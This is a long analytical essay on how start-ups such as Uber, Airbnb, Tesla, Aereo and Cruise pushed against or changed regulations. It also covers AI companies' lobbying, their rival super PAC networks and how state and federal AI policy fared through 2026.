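Tesla needed a different change in the law. Many US states require carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and the big manufacturers had failed for more than fifty years to undo these laws. Tesla, founded in 2003, planned from the beginning to sell directly to customers because it believed dealers would have little reason to promote electric cars, which need less of the servicing that dealers provide.

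Tesla's cheapest car cost about $70,000 until the mid-2010s, so the company had far fewer customers to mobilise than Uber and relied more on conventional lobbying. In Texas, it spent over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists, including a trusted adviser to Governor Rick Perry. Car dealers opposed Tesla and were used to this kind of politics. In the 2011–2012 election cycle, they and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates across the country, while Tesla gave $500.

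Tesla still won in several states, but some of the new laws left most of the barrier protecting dealers in place against later entrants. New Jersey allowed Tesla up to four dealerships. The law applied only to makers of zero-emission vehicles that already had a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Washington State did not limit the number of dealerships but also required a licence from before 2014. Elio Motors, which planned to sell a very efficient petrol car for $6,800, could not qualify in either state.

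DraftKings and FanDuel, which run online fantasy-sports contests for money, followed Uber's method more closely. Each spent more than $100 million on television advertising, and together they signed up tens of thousands of users a day. At one point they operated in 45 states and avoided the other five, where the law looked unfriendly.

In November 2015, New York's attorney general declared DraftKings' and FanDuel's contests illegal gambling and ordered the companies to stop. DraftKings responded that it had more than half a million customers in the state, and both companies sued. FanDuel had collected over 145,000 petition signatures in two weeks that autumn. Both companies were still operating in New York in early 2016 while the case continued.

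Popularity was a weaker argument for them than for Uber. A small group of expert players won most of the prize money, so many of the fans who signed petitions were probably losing money overall. The law also aimed partly to protect people from their own gambling, and people may need that protection even if many of them enjoy the game.

### Whether the strategy is legitimate

Uber broke rules that many economists thought harmful, and millions of people liked the result. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, Hughes argues that the strategy is still presumptively wrong in a democracy.

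His argument starts from the fact that every company expects others to leave its money and premises alone. Companies own much of their property only because of the law, since financial assets and most modern money would not exist without a legal system. The law also determines how businesses may use their property to compete. If a city requires medallions, a cab owner who has one is legally entitled to face competition only from others who follow the rules. On this argument, a company acts unfairly if it ignores that entitlement while insisting on its own property rights.

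Hughes makes an exception for laws that nobody could reasonably defend, such as racial segregation. He puts a 2014 French taxi law close to that category because it barred car services from showing customers a vehicle's location before they booked and made drivers return to base between rides. He sees no purpose in these requirements except to protect taxis from competition. American taxi rules were easier to defend. Cities introduced medallions during the Great Depression, when desperate drivers had pushed fares so low that they could not maintain their cars. Investors now own most medallions, so the system no longer protects drivers' income as intended, but limiting the number of cars can still reduce traffic. One study found that ride companies were the largest contributor to the growth in San Francisco's congestion between 2010 and 2016.

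A company might reply that it is happy for others to break laws too, as long as they are trying to improve those laws. Hughes answers with the example of a woman who thinks the public should have a right to walk across private land. If she and enough others start doing it, trespass law will stop working, because the police can't watch every field. Landowners could then lose even if they had persuaded most voters to keep the law. He says the same can happen with short-term rentals. If a tenth of a city's residents ignore the rules, the city may be unable to catch them.

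He concludes that a business must obey a regulation it dislikes if three conditions hold:

- It relies on large or complex property rights of its own.
- Well-informed people can reasonably think the regulation is just.
- The political process gives people a meaningful chance to argue for a change.

Real democracies often fail the third test for ordinary citizens. Hughes thinks people whom politicians ignore may sometimes be justified in breaking an unjust law to undermine it. That justification doesn't apply to a company with money and connections.

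Philadelphia is a difficult case for this theory. The Philadelphia Parking Authority regulated the city's taxis, and medallion owners appear to have strongly influenced it. A Republican governor had appointed most of its board, although the city was overwhelmingly Democratic. Hughes accepts that Uber may have been entitled to start operating there while the law was unclear, but he argues that it should have stopped once the court ruled against it and taken its case to the state legislature. He offers Uber's success in the legislature in 2016 as evidence that legislators would have listened earlier.

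That evidence is weak. By 2016, Uber had been carrying passengers in Philadelphia for two years, and the legislature may have listened because so many people depended on it. Hughes's better argument is that Uber was already spending money on lobbying by 2014, which suggests that it could at least get a hearing. But getting a hearing is much easier than winning, and the history of taxi regulation suggests that a company with no local customers would probably have lost.

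Michael Kang sees some democratic value in breaking the rules. Taxi regulations had survived for decades with little public attention, and they often protected existing companies. When Uber started operating, officials had to decide publicly whether the old rules should apply, and voters had by then tried the alternative. Kang compares the result to a referendum. He builds on Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal's argument that squatters and file-sharers can force governments to update property law.

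Kang does not defend every company that uses the strategy. The public may side with the regulator, as it did in some disputes over electric scooters, and then the company should lose. His argument also depends on officials making a real decision, but a company benefits as much from an unenforced law as from a repealed one. If a regulator gives up because enforcement is too difficult, the public has had no more say than the landowners in Hughes's example.

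Even a real decision may poorly reflect what the public wants. Uber organised its riders and drivers, but nobody did the same for people stuck in traffic. Barry and Pollman note that popular support is weak evidence that a change is good if the change harms people outside the city or if users misunderstand what they are getting. Such support also doesn't show that people favour every part of a company's programme. Riders who wanted more cars on the road did not necessarily endorse the weaker background checks and lower insurance requirements that Uber often also sought.

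New York's 2015 dispute fits Kang's account fairly well, despite the misleading button, because an elected mayor made a proposal and withdrew it under public pressure. Austin fits less well, because Uber lost a city vote there and the state overrode the city's rules the following year. Texas legislators are elected too, and they may reasonably want one set of rules for the whole state. But a company can't claim to be leaving the decision to voters if it appeals to them when it expects to win and turns to a higher authority when it has lost.

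## Airbnb and other cases where the strategy was checked

Airbnb's website lets people rent out homes and spare rooms to travellers. Many cities allowed only hotels and similar businesses to offer short stays, and Airbnb, like Uber, often took bookings before pressing for new rules. By 2016 it had changed the law in many cities, according to Pollman and Barry. It has since lost most of its short-stay business in New York, but its overall revenue has kept growing.

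### The San Francisco vote of 2015

San Francisco, where Airbnb has its headquarters, legalised short lets in 2014. Hosts had to register with the city, and could let a home for at most 90 nights a year when they weren't staying there. Few seem to have registered. Share Better SF, a group that wanted stricter rules, claimed that 94 percent of Airbnb's 6,000 listings in the city were unregistered and illegal, as Inverse's *Airbnb Dodges Prop F Short-Term Rental Measure in San Francisco* reported.

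The group backed Proposition F, a November 2015 ballot measure that would have cut the limit to 75 nights, whether or not the host was at home, and raised the penalties. Neighbours who sued hosts for breaking the rules could have won large payments, according to SmartCompany.

Airbnb spent $8.4 million against the measure. Its supporters, who included housing activists, hotels and hotel workers' unions, spent about $800,000 according to a count quoted by Talking Biz News, or less than $500,000 according to SmartCompany. Iyengar (2015) reported that Airbnb hired a former political strategist and spent $2 million sending 400 people door to door. The measure failed, with 55 percent of voters against it. Fortune (2015) calculated that Airbnb spent more than $113 for each vote against the measure.

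It is hard to know how many votes the money changed. A poll shortly before election day also found 55 percent against Proposition F, but Airbnb had already spent heavily by then. San Francisco had only 0.3 percent of Airbnb's properties, according to R Street Institute's *Prop F fails, but news not all rosy for Airbnb*, so the city alone could hardly have justified the expense. But a defeat at home might have encouraged other cities, and the size of the campaign showed them that a fight with Airbnb would be expensive.

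The victory didn't last even in San Francisco. In 2016 the city's Board of Supervisors passed a rule that penalised booking sites for taking fees on unregistered homes. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017 and agreed to drop hosts who had not registered. By early 2018 its listings in the city had fallen by about half.

Just after the vote, Airbnb announced that it would help hosts set up clubs in 100 cities to campaign for home sharing. It still relies on hosts for political support. In 2026, Philadelphia's mayor proposed taxing short lets at 21.5 percent and hotels at 16.1 percent. Airbnb paid for an open letter against the plan, which more than 250 hosts signed, according to PhillyVoice's *With Philly budget vote looming, Airbnb launches ad campaign* (2026). A host may have thousands of dollars a year at stake. But a city has far fewer Airbnb hosts than Uber riders, and Airbnb's guests can't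 make up the difference because most of them live elsewhere and can't vote there.

### New York makes booking sites check

New York City has restricted lets of less than 30 days since the late 1960s. Residents may take in two paying guests while staying in the home, but may not rent out a whole flat for a weekend. Many did so through Airbnb anyway. By 2018, hosts were using as many as 18,000 homes as illegal short lets, according to an estimate in the New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. That year the city passed a law requiring booking sites to hand over hosts' details every month, but Airbnb sued and a federal judge blocked it. THE CITY (2023), a local news site, wrote that the ban on such lets "has resisted enforcement until now".

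Local Law 18, which the city adopted in January 2022, mostly kept the old limits but required booking sites to help enforce them. Hosts must register, and a site must check the registration before it processes a booking. Airbnb sued again, and in August 2023 a judge rejected its challenge, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2023) explained. Enforcement began on 5 September. By then the city had received more than 3,800 applications and approved 290, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb and Vrbo hosts under new restrictions*.

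A simplified example shows why checking bookings works better than pursuing individual hosts. Suppose a city has 20,000 illegal listings, each earning its host $15,000 a year, and enough inspectors to catch 1,000 hosts a year. If the fine is $5,000, each host has a 5 percent chance of paying it, an expected cost of $250 a year, so nearly all of them will keep renting. Now suppose the city can fine the booking site $1,500 for each unregistered booking, on which the site earns $100. Even if the city finds only one in ten of these bookings, the expected fine is $150, which is more than the site earns. The site will block these bookings itself, and the city will need very few inspectors.

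In *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) point out that rules usually assume a particular kind of business. A fire chief can easily arrange an inspection with the staff of a 500-room hotel, but not with a homeowner who lets a spare room ten days a year and works during office hours. New York got round the problem by regulating a few booking companies as well as thousands of hosts.

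*Three Years of Local Law 18* (Lane, 2026), an article for property investors, reports that active listings fell from about 22,000 before enforcement to about 4,000 by mid-2024. Brick Underground puts the starting figure at nearly 40,000, but that includes Airbnb listings in the city for longer stays. It also reports that the city had 3,522 approved hosts in June 2026. Airbnb calls the law a "de facto ban" on its page *New York, NY*, while the city says the law only prevents rentals that were already illegal. Both descriptions are fair, because illegal rentals seem to have been most of Airbnb's short-stay business there.

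Airbnb has so far failed to reopen the New York market. A bill introduced in April 2026 would let owners of one- and two-family homes host four adult guests and be away during the stay, according to El Diario NY's *Airbnb en Nueva York podría permitir 4 huéspedes sin anfitrión* (2026). On 30 November, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, publicly asked Mayor Zohran Mamdani for a meeting about letting people rent out their main homes. City Hall replied that it was not seeking a change, and the bill was still in committee on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026).

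Critics blame the law for hotel prices, which Lane says rose by 21 percent in three years. Rents rose by 14.8 percent over the same period, so the law has not obviously helped tenants. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the law. The 18,000 homes were about half a percent of the city's housing, so even if all of them returned to ordinary tenants, the effect on rents would be hard to see.

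### Neighbours, hotels and unions

Uber added to congestion, but few people stuck in traffic could blame a particular Uber car. Airbnb's harms are easier to trace. Tenants know when a landlord has ended their lease to take in tourists, and neighbours know which house's party guests keep them awake. San Bernardino, California, had about 108 short lets among roughly 65,000 households and had received five formal complaints in four years, about problems such as street fights, loud music and rubbish. The city manager recommended regulation, but in April 2026 the council voted 4–3 for a ban, according to IE Community News' *San Bernardino Bans Airbnb, Vrbo Rentals After 5 Documented Complaints* (2026).

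Airbnb also faces well-organised opponents. New York's hotel workers' union, the Hotel & Gaming Trades Council, represents 40,000 people. It championed the state's restrictions on short lets and has helped several candidates reach higher office, according to Commercial Observer's *Rich Maroko Runs Perhaps the Most Powerful U.S. Union* (2026). Hotel owners bargain against the union over wages but gain from the same restrictions. Tenants' groups also want the restrictions, to protect housing. The hotels and tenants' groups are close to the bootleggers and Baptists, respectively, in Yandle's account of such alliances.

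In Los Angeles, Airbnb's political work became an election issue. Hosts there may rent out only their main home, and Airbnb wants the city to allow second homes before the 2028 Olympics. Mayor Karen Bass proposed a temporary loosening in her budget, with Airbnb paying some of its taxes early. Her challenger, Nithya Raman, attacked this as a "sweetheart deal" that Airbnb had lobbied for. Airbnb put more than $4.1 million into groups supporting Bass and $2.1 million into the city attorney's race, and its side lost both races, as Rainey reported in *Airbnb poured more than $6M into the LA mayoral and city attorney races* (2026). It also spent more than $1.3 million on two open council seats, which were still too close to call when Bass conceded. Voters choose a mayor for many reasons, so the result doesn't prove that Airbnb's support hurt Bass, but the company now faces a mayor-elect who has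 promised stricter enforcement.

Similarly, Airbnb's campaign against a tax on holiday lets in San Diego prompted a new disclosure law, according to Granata (2026) in *Airbnb's Spending Against One Tax Made Up a Quarter of San Diego*. The campaign accounted for a quarter of one category of reported lobbying spending there since 2019.

### Barcelona, and Airbnb's results

In June 2024, Barcelona's mayor, Jaume Collboni, announced that the city would end even legal tourist lets by allowing all 10,101 of its tourist-flat licences to expire in November 2028. Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the regional law behind the plan in March 2025. Two months later, Spain ordered Airbnb to take down about 65,000 listings that the government said broke advertising rules, many because they showed no licence number. City elections in 2027 could still change Barcelona's plan, but it shows that a licence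 may protect a business only until policy changes.

These losses have barely affected Airbnb's total revenue. In its lawsuit against New York, the company put its 2022 net revenue from short lets in the city at $85 million, about 1 percent of its worldwide revenue of $8.4 billion. Worldwide revenue reached $11.1 billion in 2024, the first full year after enforcement began. Airbnb operates in so many places that restrictions in any one city do it little harm. Hosts can't spread their risk this way, and Airbnb estimates that the New York rules have cost them more than $320 million, though El Diario NY notes that the company has an interest in a high figure.

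Airbnb has also found ways to grow that don't depend on changing housing law. In 2026 it added boutique and independent hotels in 20 cities, according to La Opinión's *Brian Chesky cuenta por qué Airbnb dejó atrás el lema "forget hotels"* (2026).

### Aereo, Libra and Cruise

Aereo, a start-up that streamed broadcast television over the internet for about $8 a month, was much less able to survive a defeat. American cable companies pay broadcasters to carry their channels, but anyone may pick up the same signals free with an aerial. Aereo built banks of tiny aerials and assigned one to each viewer, so it could argue that it was only renting out equipment. An appeals court accepted this in 2013. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Aereo was performing the programmes publicly, much like a cable company, and so needed the copyright owners' permission.

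Aereo, which had fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013, shut down its service and asked its customers to write to Congress. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. The broadcasters, like Napster's opponents, could go straight to court. Aereo's entire business also depended on a single legal question, which one court could settle for the whole country.

In June 2019, Facebook, which had more than two billion users, announced a digital currency called Libra that it planned to back with a basket of national currencies and government debt. More than two dozen partners joined the project. Finance ministers and central bankers feared that a private currency on that scale would weaken their control over money. Facebook promised not to launch Libra without American regulators' approval, so regulators could stop it by withholding approval. In October, two senators warned Visa, Mastercard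 and Stripe that taking part could bring them closer scrutiny, and all three left within days.

Libra later shrank to a plan for a digital dollar, took the name Diem and sold its assets in early 2022. Unlike Uber, it had no users yet who would miss it, and Facebook's size made regulators more worried. The $5 billion privacy penalty that Facebook agreed to pay in the summer of 2019 also hurt its case.

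Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost permission it had won. In August 2023 a California commission allowed it and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite the city's objections. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

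The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, partly by showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account of the video, but a law firm it hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December. Waymo kept its permits and expanded under the same rules, which suggests that Cruise failed more because of the crash and how it handled it than because of any general hostility to driverless cars.

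### How 23andMe won authorisation

23andMe, which sells DNA tests by post, regained a regulator's trust. It had been telling customers about their risk of diseases without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. In November 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the test. The FDA complained that, after more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails, the company had still not shown that its results were accurate. The agency worried, for example, that a false result for breast-cancer risk could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery.

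The company stopped giving health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry reports, so it still had some income while it tested whether its results were accurate and whether ordinary customers could understand them. In 2015 the FDA authorised a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and in 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease.

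This worked because the FDA objected to missing evidence, which 23andMe could supply. More data would not have helped Aereo, because its aerials already worked as it said. But authorisation did not secure 23andMe's business. Most customers had no reason to buy a second test, hackers stole data on nearly seven million people in 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025.

### When political work fails

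A large budget is not enough to win a ballot measure. On the day Airbnb defeated Proposition F, Ohio voters rejected a measure to legalise cannabis on which the group ResponsibleOhio had spent more than $20 million. According to Pollman and Barry, the measure would have allowed growing at only ten sites, all of which the group owned. This would have given its sponsors a monopoly, so even people who wanted legal cannabis had a reason to vote against it.

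Political work is most likely to fail when the person deciding loses little by refusing. A judge loses no votes by ruling against a popular service, and a central banker who blocks a currency that doesn't exist yet takes nothing away from anyone. Politicians also risk little by refusing when the company's opponents can offer as many votes as its supporters, as the hotel union and tenants' groups can in New York.

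A refusal must also be enforceable. Uber and the early Airbnb gained time because cities would have had to pursue drivers and hosts one by one. That advantage disappears once a city can check each transaction through the company itself. A company like Cruise hardly has it, because it runs a few hundred easily recognised cars under a permit that officials can suspend in a day. Such a company needs the regulator's trust for as long as it operates, so a misleading report can harm it far more than an unfavourable rule.

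### What the famous winners leave out

People who study how start-ups change the law tend to choose ones they have heard of, which are mostly the survivors. Suppose 100 start-ups enter a market before the law allows it and 10 succeed, while 25 similar start-ups wait for permission and 5 succeed. The start-ups that waited have the higher success rate, 20 percent compared with 10 percent. But two-thirds of the successful companies entered early, so someone who studied only those successes would probably recommend entering early.

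This error comes from leaving out the firms that failed, unlike the selection bias in lobbying studies. Pollman and Barry mention the bankruptcies of Aereo and Napster in a footnote, but most of their examples come from Uber and Tesla.

An account of a lobbying success can also stop too early. One written about Proposition F in November 2015 would record Airbnb's victory but miss the later collapse in listings. Uber's best-known win, when New York dropped its proposed cap on the company in July 2015, lasted three years. In August 2018 the City Council stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. The delay was still valuable to Uber, which added tens of thousands of cars in the meantime.

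Famous defeats are no more representative, so Aereo, Libra and Cruise can show how political work fails but not how often. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of ventures drawn up before their results were known. Baumgartner and his colleagues came close to this with their random sample of issues before Congress. A similar list of start-ups would be harder to compile, because many close before any regulator or reporter notices them.

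## The political work of AI companies since 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first registered to lobby the US government in 2023. It spent at least $50,000 on lobbying between July and September that year, according to Axios, while Meta spent $5.1 million. Three years later Anthropic was spending about $2 million a quarter. By then AI companies and their investors were also funding two rival election networks, and Congress had still not passed a general law on AI.

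### Lobbying

Between July and September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each was the company's highest quarterly figure on record, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. The three figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying statute's. The different definitions make the figures a poor basis for ranking the companies, but it isn't clear why they would make POGO's total higher.

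The companies' combined spending rose 61 percent in a year, by POGO's count. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Nvidia's spending grew from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had passed $6 million by September.

These sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, a rule that raised the company's value by a thousandth of one percent would add $15 million, enough to pay for seven quarters of lobbying at its current rate.

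The companies lobby on many issues besides AI safety. Anthropic's filing lists children's online safety, chip exports and a bill that would shift electricity costs from households to data-centre companies. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The companies also want to influence how the government controls new models. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

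Most people who lobby on AI represent clients other than AI companies. For the Public Citizen report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. The number of lobbyists whose disclosures mentioned these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of lobbyist-client pairings.

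The count includes anyone who reported one of these subjects even once in the year, so it overstates how many people work mainly on AI. It also misses some data-centre lobbying that clients described as "energy infrastructure". Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. The clients also have different aims. Record companies, for instance, have lobbied over the use of AI in creative works, where their interests often conflict with those of AI developers.

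### Two election networks

AI donors copied their election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. That industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, punishing candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Sledge (2026) describes Fairshake as the model for a new type of corporate super PAC in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

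The super PAC network Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

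Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the second network. Anthropic stipulated that the money must not be used on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. Even with that condition, Anthropic's gift may leave other donors' money free for campaign advertising.

Much of the advertising appealed to ordinary party loyalty. A Leading the Future group praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026) found both advertisements while analysing more than 300 online video campaigns for *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

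The money is also hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

According to a news agency tally published by NDTV Profit after the November 2026 elections, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. A separate tracker puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals differ partly because they cover different spending. Leading the Future, for example, also spent over $2 million in the Florida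 governor's race. Federal records also risk double counting, because $47 million of the $52 million the main committee paid out up to 14 October went to other committees, which could then spend it again.

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. On average, about 43 of the 48 would win even if the network's money had no effect. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

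In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who wins, and a donor can affect it. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it thought it could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. A donor may also support a candidate who is sure to win, in the hope that the candidate will listen to it later. But candidates may still disagree with the donors who supported them. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect, publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the advertisement, has called for "federal guardrails".

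### The Bores primary and the November elections

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

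Almost twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him, so the result is weak evidence that spending decides elections. The two campaigns may have cancelled each other out, or neither may have mattered much. Leading the Future also didn't gain an obvious ally in Congress, but it could hope to have warned other legislators, which is the purpose of Fairshake's strategy.

If that was the aim, pursuing it harmed the network. The race mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Bores later told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

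In the general election, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million (more than $4.1 million by the agency tally) on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler interpret the elections as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Public First helped elect Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who had both written major state AI laws.

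Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans that year. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, including those backed by the pro-regulation side. Graham's defeat is therefore hard to blame on her donors, though their support evidently wasn't enough for her to win.

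Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others only required approval or changed zoning. People who vote against a nearby data centre because of, say, its noise don't necessarily support safety tests on AI models. Still, politicians could also see that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

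### What the companies asked for and what they got

Many AI companies most want federal pre-emption of state AI laws. They argue that developers cannot easily follow dozens of different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

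Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Privacy advocates say that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

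Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sought a compromise. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan announced a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws and let states keep stricter ones, nearly the opposite of what the industry had asked for.

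Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, has said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. This threshold usually helps an industry, since blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. But pre-empting state laws also requires an act of Congress, so the threshold makes pre-emption harder too, and state laws remain in force while Congress does nothing.

The industry's record in the states is mixed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled. In Utah, a safety bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated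 a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

California and New York passed laws regulating the most advanced AI models despite industry opposition, but in milder forms than their sponsors first proposed. Governor Newsom vetoed a demanding California bill in 2024. In 2025 he signed a narrower one, endorsed by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and reduce the maximum fines.

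European companies obtained a delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025, dozens of chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a shorter one that November, and the resulting law moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Technology firms spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2021, according to a study quoted in Swissinfo's *Empresas de IA intensifican campañas de influencia para pesar en medidas regulatorias*. There was also pressure for delay because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

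Nvidia won the clearest concession to a single company. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and the company later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November, after a scandal involving Huang, members of both parties pushed to add stricter export controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Huang's close relationship with Trump was of little use in Congress, which leaders of both parties were urging to act.

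On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed a White House accord on internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The accord suited companies that wanted to avoid new legal duties, at least until the next Congress. Anthropic got less of what it had asked for, because Amodei had called on Congress to require transparency and outside audits.

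### Has the industry captured AI policy?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI: technology changes fast, a few firms are very rich, and regulators know less than the companies they oversee. Laffont and Tirole modelled the third problem, in which regulators depend on companies for information. For example, a government that wants to know what a new model can do may have to ask its developer.

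Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 by direct advocacy and 10 by influencing academic research. The interviews gathered informed opinions about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States and weren't designed to measure whether it had.

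Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a larger catalogue in 2026. According to Yokota (2026), in *From 'Merchants of Doubt' to 'Captors of Regulation'*, it uses 100 articles and 249 cases to sort the industry's methods into five categories and 27 mechanisms. The catalogue helps readers recognise a tactic, but it can't show how often the tactic works, just as a list of famous start-ups can't show how often start-ups succeed.

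The Senate's 99–1 vote shows that the industry can also fail. Colorado comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires proof that an industry's own efforts turned policy away from the public interest. Legislators had passed a law to protect the public, a company sued, and the state weakened the law. But the federal government also sued, and some legislators may have decided that the original law was unworkable. Nvidia's lobbying and the concession it received are both well documented, but the administration had its own reason to grant the concession, since Trump had said the government would take a 25 percent share of the sales.

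The evidence does not fully support the general claim that companies have captured AI policy. They have weakened or delayed particular rules, often with White House support, but have failed to get the national law that most of them wanted. The years without federal safety rules may partly reflect the industry's success, but Congress is often slow to pass laws on anything, and many companies have been lobbying for a federal law that would replace state laws.

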